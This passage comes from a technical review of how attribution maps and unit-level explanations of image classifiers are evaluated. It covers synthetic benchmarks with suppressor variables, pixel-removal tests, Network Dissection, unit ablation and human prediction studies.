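| Which inputs can an engineer remove without changing the predictions? | Whatever affects the output | Yes |
| Which damaged or altered pixels could change this decision? | Whatever affects the output | Yes |
| Which tissue in the scan is evidence of cancer? | Features associated with the disease | No |
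| Which variables might be unknown risk factors? | Features associated with the disease, alone or in combination | No |
| Which treatment would help this patient? | Causes of the disease or its outcome | No |

For the last question even a statistical association is not enough, since treating a symptom may leave the disease unchanged.

A regulator who checks a hiring model for sex discrimination needs both kinds of information. A high attribution for sex may mean the model treats it as evidence of how well someone will work. It may also mean the model uses it to remove a difference between men and women from another input, which makes the output less dependent on sex. To distinguish these cases, the regulator must know how sex relates to the other inputs and to job performance, which an attribution map does not show.

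## Tests of attribution maps against known answers

It is hard to judge whether an attribution map of a bird photograph is correct, because nobody knows exactly which pixels carry information about the class. Many researchers do not try, and *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) cites a survey in which one in three papers on explanation methods offered only anecdotal evidence. Researchers can instead create images in which they decide which pixels depend on the class, then measure how much of a map falls on the other pixels.

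### Two blobs and a distractor

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, built images of eight by eight pixels from three parts:

$$x = \lambda_1\,a\,y + \lambda_2\,d\,\rho + \lambda_3\,\eta .$$

The label $y$ is +1 or −1 and sets the sign of the signal pattern $a$, which has one blob in the upper left corner and one in the lower left. A random number $\rho$ sets the strength of the distractor $d$, which has blobs in the upper left and upper right. The term $\eta$ is correlated noise. A linear classifier can use the upper right corner to subtract the distractor from the upper left. But nothing in the right half of the image depends on the class, so any importance an attribution map assigns there is a false positive.

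Each map's score was the probability that a random signal pixel ranks above a random other pixel, where 0.5 is chance. With a strong signal, the classifiers were almost perfect, but LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6. Permutation importance shuffles one pixel's values across images and measures the drop in accuracy. SHAP and LRP did moderately well, while activation patterns, PatternNet and PatternAttribution scored nearly perfectly. Permutation importance and LRP gave the corner with only the distractor more importance than the corner with only the signal.

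PatternNet and PatternAttribution scored best, but they had an advantage. Their maps for a single image closely matched the average map and barely resembled the image itself. When the signal is always in the same place, a method can score well even if its maps depend little on the image being explained.

### Tetrominoes on noisy backgrounds

XAI-TRIS extends this design to non-linear tasks and moving objects. The signal in its 64-by-64 images is a tetromino, a shape made of four square blocks. Clark and colleagues used T and L tetrominoes in four tasks.

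| Task | What distinguishes the two classes |
|---|---|
| Linear | A T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, added to the background |
| Multiplicative | The same shapes in the same places, multiplied with the background |
| Moving shapes | A T or an L anywhere in the image, turned by a multiple of 90 degrees |
| XOR | Both shapes in every image, added with the same sign or with opposite signs |

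In three of the tasks, the image is $x = \alpha s + (1-\alpha)b$, where $s$ is the shape, $b$ the background and $\alpha$ the strength of the signal. In the multiplicative task it is $x = (1-\alpha s)\,b$.

The background is white noise, correlated noise or a greyscale ImageNet photograph. The correlated noise is white noise blurred with a Gaussian filter 10 pixels wide. The blurring turns pixels just outside the shape into suppressors. They resemble the background under the shape, so a network can use them to subtract that background. Four tasks and three backgrounds give twelve data sets, each with 40,000 images, of which 2,000 are for testing.

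On each data set they trained a fully connected network with four layers and a CNN with four convolutional layers. They used logistic regression only for the linear task, since it cannot solve the others. They chose $\alpha$ so that every model reached at least 80% accuracy on new images. The sixteen attribution methods included most of the common ones: plain gradients, guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, LRP, LIME, four versions of SHAP, PatternNet and PatternAttribution. They also added four baselines that do not use the model: two edge detectors (the Sobel and Laplace filters), random numbers, and the image itself.

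The correct answer is the set of pixels that the shape covers. In the linear and multiplicative tasks, the positions of both shapes count, because a missing T is as informative as an L. Clark and colleagues used three scores. Precision takes as many top-ranked pixels as the shape has and computes the fraction that lie on it. Importance mass accuracy is the share of the map's total importance that lies on the shape. The third score comes from the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to move the importance in the map onto the shape:

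$$\mathrm{EMD\ score} = 1 - \frac{\text{average distance moved}}{\text{largest distance in the image}} .$$

Suppose 60% of the importance is already in the right place and the other 40% has to move 20 pixels. The average distance moved is 8 pixels and the image's diagonal is 89, so the score is 0.91. If the 40% were twice as far away, the score would fall to 0.82, but importance mass accuracy would be 0.6 in both cases.

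No method was best overall. In most settings, scores were lower with correlated noise than with white noise, as one would expect if the maps highlight suppressors. The drop in importance mass accuracy was clearest for moving shapes. With correlated backgrounds, the Laplace filter outperformed nearly all the attribution methods on moving shapes and on XOR. Blurred noise has no sharp edges, so the tetromino's outline is easy to find without using the network.

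PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear task and best of all on XOR, where both shapes appear in every image. They did worse when the shapes moved, which fits the suspicion that they mostly reproduce an average.

Models with similar accuracy received very different maps, so a user could not tell from accuracy which network's maps were better. With moving shapes on correlated noise, the fully connected network classified 99.5% of images correctly and the CNN 100%, but the CNN's maps matched the shapes much better. With shapes in fixed positions, the fully connected network's maps were often better.

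Clark and colleagues adjusted $\alpha$ to reach the required accuracy, so the signal strength changed along with the background, for example from 0.575 to 0.375 for moving shapes. Some of the drop between backgrounds could therefore be due to the weaker signal. For XOR, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) avoided this problem in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* by keeping $\alpha$ at 0.2 while gradually replacing white noise with correlated noise. Every existing method they tested got worse as the correlation increased.

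Clark and colleagues note that the moving shapes needed a strong signal, so they stand out more than most objects in photographs do. They also note that a model may rely on only part of a shape, in which case a correct map could lose points, although importance mass accuracy avoids this problem. They tested only one CNN, mostly with the methods' default settings, and they concede that such a benchmark could reject a method that works well enough in practice.

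The Laplace filter, an edge detector, scores well because it finds the shape, but its output explains nothing about the model. This kind of benchmark can therefore identify maps that wrongly highlight the background, but a high score doesn't establish that a map reflects what the network computed.

### PatternLocal

Gjølbye and colleagues designed PatternLocal to extend the suppressor-proof activation pattern to non-linear models and single images. The method starts from a linear approximation to the network near the image, such as LIME's, then uses the training data near that image to convert the approximation's weights into a pattern.

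They illustrate it with a version of XOR. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be independent signals with variance 1, and $d$ a distractor with variance $\sigma_d^2$. The model receives

$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d,$$

and has to predict whether $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same sign. The third input is a suppressor. The function $f(x) = (x_1-x_3)(x_2+x_3)$ equals $s_1s_2$, so its sign gives the right answer every time. Its gradient is

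$$w = (s_2,\; s_1,\; s_1-s_2),$$

because the first bracket equals $s_1$, the second equals $s_2$, and $x_3$ appears in them with opposite signs.

If $s_1=2$ and $s_2=1$, the gradient is $(1,2,1)$, and the suppressor looks as important as the first input.

PatternLocal treats $\hat y = w\cdot x$ as the local model's output and computes

$$a_j = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[x_j,\hat y]}{\mathrm{var}[\hat y]+\lambda},$$

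where training examples closer to the image get more weight, and $\lambda$ stabilises the estimate. The covariances of $x_3$ with the three inputs are $\sigma_d^2$, $-\sigma_d^2$ and $\sigma_d^2$, so

$$\mathrm{cov}[x_3,\hat y] = \sigma_d^2\,(w_1-w_2+w_3) = \sigma_d^2\,(s_2-s_1+s_1-s_2) = 0 .$$

In the example, the distractor cancels out, leaving $\hat y = s_1+2s_2$, so an input that consists only of the distractor is unrelated to the output. With $\lambda=0$, the pattern is $(0.2, 0.4, 0)$.

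The suppressor's score of exactly zero depends on using the covariances of the whole data set, and weighting by distance changes them. With $\sigma_d=1$ and Gaussian weights of standard deviation 1, the suppressor's score is 18% of the second input's, compared with 50% for the gradient. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, the pattern becomes proportional to the gradient again. Narrowing the neighbourhood to describe the network near one image therefore makes PatternLocal less effective at removing suppressors.

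On XAI-TRIS, with a fully connected network, PatternLocal clearly beat all the other methods on XOR and on moving shapes with white noise. On moving shapes with correlated noise, it did much better than the other attribution methods, but the Sobel and Laplace filters matched or beat it.

These results somewhat overstate how well PatternLocal performs. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned each method's settings on validation images by comparing its maps with the correct answers, which aren't available for real photographs. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, LIME had one, and plain gradients and guided backpropagation had none.

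PatternLocal also needs representative training data near every image it explains, and a hospital may be unable to share such data. The method assumes that the same position means roughly the same thing in different images. Gjølbye and colleagues consider this reasonable for standardised medical scans but not for ordinary photographs, because an object such as a bird can appear anywhere in the frame.

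### Artificial lesions in brain scans

A more realistic benchmark places artificial lesions in real brain scans. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes it as part of a platform that scores new explanation methods automatically. The scans come from 1,007 healthy adults. Each slice receives three to five pale lesions, made by blurring and thresholding random noise, and the network has to classify them as round or irregular. Round lesions have a compactness of at least 0.8 and irregular ones at most 0.4, where compactness is $4\pi A/p^2$ for a lesion with area $A$ and perimeter $p$, and equals 1 for a circle. The surrounding tissue can act as a suppressor, because it helps the network estimate what the brain would look like without the lesion.

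Gjølbye and colleagues trained a CNN that classified more than 90% of the slices correctly. For PatternLocal and LIME, they used image segments instead of single pixels because there were only 2,500 training slices, each with 16,384 pixels. The table shows how far importance would have to move, as a fraction of the maximum, and the share of importance outside the lesions. Lower is better for both. The last two columns count only attributions above 0.9 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

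| Method | Distance, all | Share outside, all | Distance, above 0.9 | Share outside, above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |
| Plain gradient | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.171 | 0.804 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |

With all attributions included, PatternLocal beat only LIME. Gjølbye and colleagues argue that people look mainly at the most important segments. Judged by those segments, PatternLocal had the shortest distance, but Integrated Gradients still placed much less importance outside the lesions on average. The results for Integrated Gradients varied widely from slice to slice. Gjølbye and colleagues' conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks is too strong.

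An earlier study with these scans compared networks with different pre-training. According to the *EXACT* paper, the maps were better when more of the network was pre-trained and when the pre-training used the same collection of scans.

### Shuffled quadrants

The images in the benchmarks so far contain an object. Lei, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024) instead used texture-like patterns in *Computational experiments with cellular-automata generated images reveal intrinsic limitations*. A cellular automaton fills an image row by row, and a fixed rule sets each pixel according to the three nearest pixels in the row above. There are 256 such rules for black and white pixels. Random first rows give a practically unlimited supply of images. The network has to distinguish these images from copies with the pixels shuffled.

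To test attribution methods, Lei and colleagues divided each image into quadrants. They left one intact, shuffled the rows in the second and the columns in the third, and shuffled both in the fourth, destroying its pattern. VGG-19, ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet still classified nearly all images correctly. A good attribution map should give the intact quadrant the most importance and the fully shuffled one the least.

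When each kind of quadrant had a fixed position, all the gradient-based methods passed for VGG-19 except deconvolution, an older relative of guided backpropagation. Several gave the intact quadrant about five times as much importance as the fully shuffled one. For GoogLeNet and ResNet-18, only two methods passed after full retraining. The ratios fell when the positions varied from image to image, and deconvolution's was close to 1. Occlusion, LIME and permutation importance failed altogether. However, occlusion covered only a tiny patch at a time, which may be too little to disturb a pattern that fills a quarter of the image.

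A method's success on one architecture is weak evidence that it works on another. Lei and colleagues also found that a VGG-19 pre-trained on ImageNet had a built-in bias toward the top left corner unless they retrained all its layers. Their fixed design placed the intact quadrant in that corner, so without the variant with random positions, this bias would have looked like a successful explanation.

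### Randomising the network's weights

Real photographs have no known correct map, so researchers have to test maps in other ways. In one test, which Rectified Gradient failed, they randomise the network's weights, starting from the output, and see whether the maps change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced it in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed when the later layers were random. Yet guided backpropagation did best in the quadrant test of Lei and colleagues. A method that picks out patterned regions in any image would produce both results.

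Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, measured the change as the rank correlation between the maps of the original and randomised networks. A value near 0 means that the maps have little in common. Averages for nine methods ranged from −0.22 to 0.19, with 0.02 for Integrated Gradients and 0.08 for plain gradients.

The main objection is that the test is far too easy to pass. A map of random numbers, drawn afresh each time, would pass with a correlation of zero. Some methods are almost bound to pass because of how they work. Møller and colleagues' own method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to produce a map from the classifier's internal activations. Randomising the classifier scrambles those activations, so the map changes whether or not it was right before. Møller and colleagues acknowledge that Ra-NEM's score of 0.05 is therefore not surprising.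 The test is most useful for exposing methods like the Laplace filter, which can do well on XAI-TRIS but would fail here because its output never depends on the network.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Another test is to remove the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure how much the network's accuracy drops. But Sundararajan and colleagues warned that a network trained only on complete images may fail on images with many blank pixels simply because they differ from its training images. For example, Carter and colleagues' networks did no better than guessing when given a random 5% of each image's pixels, while new networks trained on such images classified about half of them correctly.

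Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed remove and retrain, or ROAR, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They replaced the top-ranked 10% to 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour, then trained a new network on the altered images. Kim and colleagues also retrained a network without the top-ranked pixels to test Rectified Gradient. Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random ranking. Some variants of SmoothGrad did much better, including one that squares the gradients before averaging them. With a random 90% of pixels replaced, a retrained ResNet-50 still classified about 64% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 77% for full pictures.

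However, ROAR measures what a new network can learn, not what the original one used. Suppose the original recognises birds by their heads. If a map correctly highlights the heads and they are removed, the new network can learn to use the tails, and its accuracy may hardly fall. The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If a map always outlines the bird, the new network can recognise the bird-shaped blank, which would make a good map look bad. The pixels that Carter and colleagues selected may have revealed the class in a similar way.

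Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, compared the two ends of the ranking. Their test, DiffROAR, trains one network on images that keep only the top-ranked pixels and another on images that keep only the same number of bottom-ranked pixels:

$$\mathrm{DiffROAR} = \mathrm{accuracy}_{\text{top}} - \mathrm{accuracy}_{\text{bottom}} .$$

A random ranking scores about zero. Gradients of ordinarily trained networks often scored no better, and in those cases the pixels with the largest gradients were no more informative than those with the smallest. Gradients of adversarially trained networks scored clearly above zero. DiffROAR relies on retraining, so the objections to ROAR also apply to it.

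The BlockMNIST data set was built to find out why gradients can fail as attribution maps. Each image has two blocks, one with a handwritten digit and one with a pattern that is the same for every class. The digit is at the top in some images and at the bottom in others. Networks trained in the ordinary way classified the images almost perfectly, but their gradients highlighted the uninformative block as well as the digit.

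Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, which a single unit can illustrate. Let $u$ and $v$ measure how strongly a digit's stroke is present in the top and bottom blocks. Because the digit can be in either block, the network learns a unit such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(u+v)$. For an image with the digit at the top, $u=1$ and $v=0$, so the bottom block contributes nothing to the output. But the derivative is 1 with respect to both $u$ and $v$, because a stroke in the bottom block would also raise the output. The explanation of this image therefore reflects other images, in which the digit was at the bottom. The leakage disappeared when the digit was always at the top.

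Leakage could also be one reason why Lei and colleagues' ratios fell when the quadrants changed places. It may also cause specks on the leaves around a bird, because the bird occupied those positions in other photographs. Gradient times input would avoid leakage in this small example because $v$ is zero, but on real images it brings back the problem of choosing a baseline.

### Deletion and insertion curves

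Retraining a network for every method and every fraction of pixels is expensive, so most researchers keep the original network. They usually rely on two curves that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in 2018 along with RISE, a method that blanks out random parts of the image thousands of times and averages the masks, weighted by the class probability. The deletion curve follows the probability as the highest-ranked pixels disappear one after another. The insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first. Each score is the area under the curve. As Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, write it, the deletion score for an image with $N$ pixels is

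$$\mathrm{del} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f\big(x \text{ without its top } k \text{ pixels}\big),$$

where $f$ is the probability of the class. Suppose an image has four patches. If the probability falls to 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 as they disappear, the score is 0.125. A poor ranking that gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.05 scores 0.54. Low deletion scores and high insertion scores are good.

These scores have the problem that ROAR was meant to solve, since most images along the curves lie outside the training distribution. A sharp drop may mean that the top-ranked pixels contained the evidence, or that removing them was the quickest way to make the image look strange. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) proposes to fix this by training the model on inputs altered by the same kind of removal that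 researchers will later use to test its explanations. The paper studies text, but the argument also applies to images. If a network is trained on many half-blank pictures of birds, a bird with a missing wing is no longer outside its training distribution.

The condition is sound, but meeting it changes the network. Input dropout, for instance, made Carter and colleagues' network slightly less accurate on ordinary images. A hospital that wants to check a classifier already in use would be checking a different one. The training must also cover the whole curve, from a complete image to an empty one. Highlighting suppressors would still raise a map's score.

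### Methods trained on the test

A method can be trained to achieve low deletion and high insertion scores, as Ra-NEM is. Ranking pixels involves sorting, which gives no useful gradient because a tiny change in a pixel's score either leaves the order unchanged or makes two pixels swap places abruptly. Møller and colleagues therefore add random noise to the scores, keep the top $k$ pixels for a randomly chosen $k$, and use a smooth approximation of this selection to compute gradients. They trained Ra-NEM on 10,000 ImageNet pictures and tested it on 1,000 others.

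The measure of faithfulness is the insertion score minus the deletion score. Averaged over the networks tested, Ra-NEM reached 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE, 0.374 for Integrated Gradients and 0.294 for plain gradients. Ra-NEM took 0.004 seconds to make a map, while RISE took almost 13. On VGG-16, however, Ra-NEM came fifth, well behind RISE.

AHA, a method from Schinagl and colleagues, has the same goal. It replaces the sorted order with a table of soft assignments, which give the degree to which each pixel belongs to each rank, and trains a network to produce the map in one pass. In training, AHA ranks whole regions instead of single pixels, partly to prevent what they call pixel-level shortcut artifacts. Such shortcuts are a risk because training a network to lower a classifier's confidence by removing a few pixels is close to searching for adversarial changes, and that search can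 succeed without finding the evidence the classifier normally uses.

Møller and colleagues checked whether their result depends on what replaces the missing pixels. On the CNN ConvNeXt, Ra-NEM scored 0.466 with zeros, 0.429 with random noise and 0.261 with blur, while RISE scored 0.267, 0.266 and 0.198. Ra-NEM did better each time, but its lead fell from 0.2 with zeros to 0.06 with blur. Ra-NEM was trained with all three replacements, so this is not an independent check. Scoring Ra-NEM on images like those in XAI-TRIS would be more informative, because a map can be checked there without removing any pixels.

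### Accuracy and deletion scores on silicon wafers

In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) examined how deletion scores relate to accuracy. They trained two kinds of CNN and two kinds of vision transformer to recognise defect patterns in about 173,000 maps of faulty chips on silicon wafers. They explained the CNNs with Grad-CAM, and did the same for Swin, one of the transformers, because it keeps a grid of features like a CNN's. For ViT, the other transformer, they used attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers to estimate how much each patch contributes to the decision.

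The table gives deletion scores and balanced accuracy, which weights all nine classes equally. The first deletion column averages three training runs, and the other two come from one run each.

| Network | Balanced accuracy | Deletion, zeros | Deletion, blur | Deletion, zeros, RISE maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 90.1% | 0.525 | 0.681 | 0.130 |
| ResNet-18 with attention | 90.1% | 0.495 | 0.559 | 0.091 |
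| Swin | 82.2% | 0.432 | 0.700 | 0.096 |
| ViT | 79.9% | 0.211 | 0.693 | 0.093 |

When zeros replaced the deleted values, the least accurate network had by far the best deletion score, and the two most accurate had the worst, so higher accuracy did not come with better explanations here. The Grad-CAM maps of the two CNNs were nearly useless. They showed almost the same blob on every wafer, and their correlation with the positions of the faulty chips was at most 0.04, compared with 0.32 for ViT's maps.

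The differences in score came from the maps, not the networks. When Jia and colleagues explained all four networks with RISE, the differences almost vanished and every score improved. RISE has an advantage in this test because it also works by setting pixels to zero. Grad-CAM is at a disadvantage, at least for Swin, whose last layer has only a two-by-two grid of positions for images this small.

Using blur as the replacement changed the order completely. ResNet-18 had the best score, and ViT was almost level with Swin at the bottom. Jia and colleagues suggest that a compact cluster of faulty chips remains recognisable to the network after blurring, which gives a worse score to a map that locates the cluster precisely. Zero is a natural replacement on wafers, where it stands for the empty background, but photographs have no such value. Jia and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score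 depends on the combination of network, method and replacement, and that reports should state all three.

### Comparison with expert markings

Jia and colleagues also tested the four kinds of network on photographs of manufactured objects, such as carpets and transistors, in which people had outlined the defects. They measured the overlap between each map and the outlined area as a fraction of the total area covered by either. ViT's maps had the highest overlap, 0.24, but the worst deletion score, 0.77. ResNet-18's maps had the best deletion score, 0.41, but an overlap of only 0.13. The two measures can therefore rank the same maps in opposite orders. This experiment used one training run per network, so the exact figures matter less than the disagreement between the measures.

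*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven attribution methods with radiologists' outlines of the signs of disease on chest X-rays. A separate group of radiologists marked the same images to show how well people agree. Grad-CAM generally located the signs best of the seven methods, but all of them did significantly worse than the second group of radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for signs that were small or had complicated shapes, and Grad-CAM did better when the network was more confident.

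Poor overlap may mean that the map misrepresents the network, or that the network relies on something the radiologists did not mark. The comparison cannot distinguish between the two. An accurate map of the pneumonia detector that relied on a hospital's metal token, for example, would not overlap with the diseased lung.

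## Explaining units inside the network, and whether people can use the explanations

An attribution map shows which parts of an image influenced a network's output, but not which features in those parts did. If the map highlights a bird's head, the network may have responded to the beak, the colour or the texture of the feathers. To find out which, researchers study the units between the pixels and the class scores. In a CNN, a unit usually means one filter and the feature map it produces.

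*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes a layer's activations as a cube whose height and width are positions in the image and whose depth is the list of filters. A heat map adds up the contributions of all filters at each position. Adding up over positions instead gives one score per filter, based on each activation times the derivative of the class score with respect to that activation. For a photograph of a labrador, these scores can show that a filter for floppy ears supported the decision.

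Distractors can still make the scores for individual units misleading. In the earlier example, the network subtracts a second unit's leaf brightness from a first unit's mixture of plumage and leaves. The units' scores are 8 and −3, which wrongly suggests that the leaves are evidence against a bird. The scores are also useless to anyone who does not know what each unit responds to.

### Images that maximise a unit's response

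One way to find out is to construct an image that activates the unit as strongly as possible. This is called activation maximisation, and the result is a feature visualisation. If $a_u(x)$ is the average activation of unit $u$ for image $x$, the problem is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \;\big[a_u(x) - \lambda R(x)\big],$$

where $R$ penalises unnatural images and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The procedure usually starts from random noise and repeatedly moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the expression in brackets. Training adjusts the weights and keeps the images fixed, while activation maximisation does the reverse.

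Without the penalty, the result looks like noise. In the earlier score, 100 plumage pixels each have a weight of 0.05, and 1,000 leaf pixels have weights of +0.01 for a random half and −0.01 for the rest. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, the highest-scoring image sets all the plumage pixels to 1, the leaf pixels with positive weights to 1, and those with negative weights to 0. Most of the image is then black and white static, which adds 500 × 0.01 = 5 to the score, as much as the plumage does. In a photograph, the effects of the leaf pixels would nearly cancel.

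In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert report the same problem in real CNNs and connect it to adversarial examples. They suspect that pooling and strides contribute, because both produce checkerboard patterns in the gradient, but they do not claim to fully understand the cause.

They describe three kinds of constraint. The first penalises differences between neighbouring pixels or blurs the image at every step, which also suppresses real edges. The second shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step, so only patterns that survive these changes can grow. In the example, a one-pixel shift leaves at least 90 of the 100 pixels in a square patch of plumage in place, so the patch still adds at least 4.5. The static no longer matches the weights, so its contribution averages out to about zero. The third uses a second network, trained on photographs,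 to keep the image realistic. This gives the most lifelike pictures but makes it unclear which details come from the unit and which from the second network.

A clear optimised image can still mislead readers about what a unit detects. For one unit, the image seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. When Olah and colleagues optimised several images at once and rewarded them for differing from one another, some had no eyes, which suggested that the unit mainly detects fur. Photographs from the data set that activated the unit supported this, including one of a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur.

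A more general objection is that researchers adjusted these constraints until the pictures made sense to them. Another work titled *Feature Visualization*, an essay by Explainable Intelligent Systems, argues that clear pictures therefore cannot be evidence that the network is easy to understand. It recommends using the pictures to form hypotheses but not to confirm them. Nobody has ruled out that the network uses the suppressed high-frequency patterns to classify photographs, and the work on non-robust features gives some reason to think it does.

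Searching the data set for photographs that strongly activate the unit avoids artificial constraints, but features occur together in photographs. If every picture with a beak also has feathers, the examples cannot show which of the two the unit detects.

### Matching units to named concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the inspection of pictures with a measurement. They combined several collections of images in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures, colours and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions, and marked the regions above that level. They then compared these regions with every concept:

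$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{area covered by both the unit and the concept}}{\text{area covered by either}},$$

with both areas summed over the images. If a unit marks 100 pixels, a concept covers 300 and 40 of these overlap, the IoU (intersection over union) is 40/360, or 0.11. A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

Bau and colleagues checked the labels by showing people the 15 images that most strongly activated each unit in AlexNet, an early CNN with five convolutional layers. For the units in the last convolutional layer that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, partly because the collection had few concepts for simple patterns.

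Network Dissection also tested whether single units match named concepts more often than random mixtures of units do. The experiment replaced the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random mixtures of all 256, using a rotation that the next layer could reverse exactly. The network's predictions would be the same, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, so single units match named concepts far more often than random mixtures do. Two networks can therefore make identical predictions and differ greatly in how interpretable their units are.

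*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) finds the detailed results weak. The best units shown had an IoU of about 0.3, only a small fraction of units in the most interpretable network exceeded 0.04, and only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit. Some of these low scores are due to the threshold. A unit that marks 0.5% of the area can reach an IoU of only about 0.1 for a concept that covers 5%, even if every marked pixel is correct.

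A unit with a low IoU can still be a good detector. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined a VGG-16 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. One unit matched aeroplanes with an IoU of 0.09, although the training labels named scenes, such as runways and hangars, rather than aeroplanes. With a simple threshold, this unit alone distinguished ImageNet's aeroplanes from its other objects with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

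### Switching units off

A unit can match a concept without affecting the network's decisions. To test whether it does affect them, researchers set its output to zero and measure the change in accuracy. An earlier study found that units responding selectively to one class matter little for overall accuracy, and concluded that studying them could be misleading.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) found that switching off a single unit can sharply reduce accuracy on some classes while barely changing overall accuracy. When a unit that responds to beds was switched off in an AlexNet trained on scenes, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Switching off a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For more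 than half the units in the last convolutional layer, switching off the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the typical effect, but the affected classes also matched what the units responded to, which chance would not explain.

Bau and colleagues applied the same test to groups of units. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows accuracy in distinguishing ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing gives 50%.

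| Units in the last convolutional layer | Ski resort accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% |
| Without the 4 most important | 64.0% |
| Without the 20 most important | 53.5% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% |

Without those 20 units, accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. The pattern was similar for other scenes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training images and measured accuracy on new ones, so the result does not come from selecting units that happened to matter in the test images.

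These experiments show that the network needs the units, but not that the labels are exactly right. A unit labelled "snow" might respond to any smooth white surface, and switching it off would still reduce accuracy on ski resorts. A better test of a label is whether it lets someone predict what the unit will do.

### Can people predict what a unit responds to?

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues took photographs that strongly activated a unit in GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) and made two copies of each. They covered a different part of each copy with a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels, placing one square to reduce the unit's activation as much as possible and the other to reduce it as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

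In total, 323 people took part online, and the main comparison had 50 in each of five groups. Each person judged 18 pairs, for units from two branches in each of nine layers. Four groups could look at nine reference images that showed what activates the unit, and the fifth group had none. Two of the researchers also did the task as experts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Reference images | Online participants | Experts |
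|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67 | 69 |
| Natural | 67 | 73 |
| Synthetic and natural | 67 | 68 |
| Natural, blurred except for the most important patch | 66 | 70 |
| None | 60 | 62 |

Synthetic images helped, but no more than photographs did. This contradicts the main argument for them, which is that they isolate what causes a unit's response. Participants who saw no reference images still beat chance, because a square over a blank sky usually matters less than one over an animal. Always choosing the copy whose square hid the less varied part of the picture was correct 63% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that they tested only one kind of change, and that their fixed-size squares could not always cover exactly the part that mattered.

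Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) asked in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* whether larger and newer networks have more interpretable units. Larger networks might, because they have more units to divide their features among. The researchers compared nine networks, which ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt, with 89 million, and had been trained on between one million and 400 million images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units.

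The task was easier than in 2021. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that weakly activated it, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. With natural images as references, they were right about 80% of the time for every network. A network's size, training data and accuracy on ImageNet made no practical difference. ConvNeXt and the vision transformer ViT did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, the oldest network in the comparison.

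Synthetic references helped less than natural ones for every network where the researchers compared the two. They helped more for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for an ordinary one, but natural photographs were still much better.

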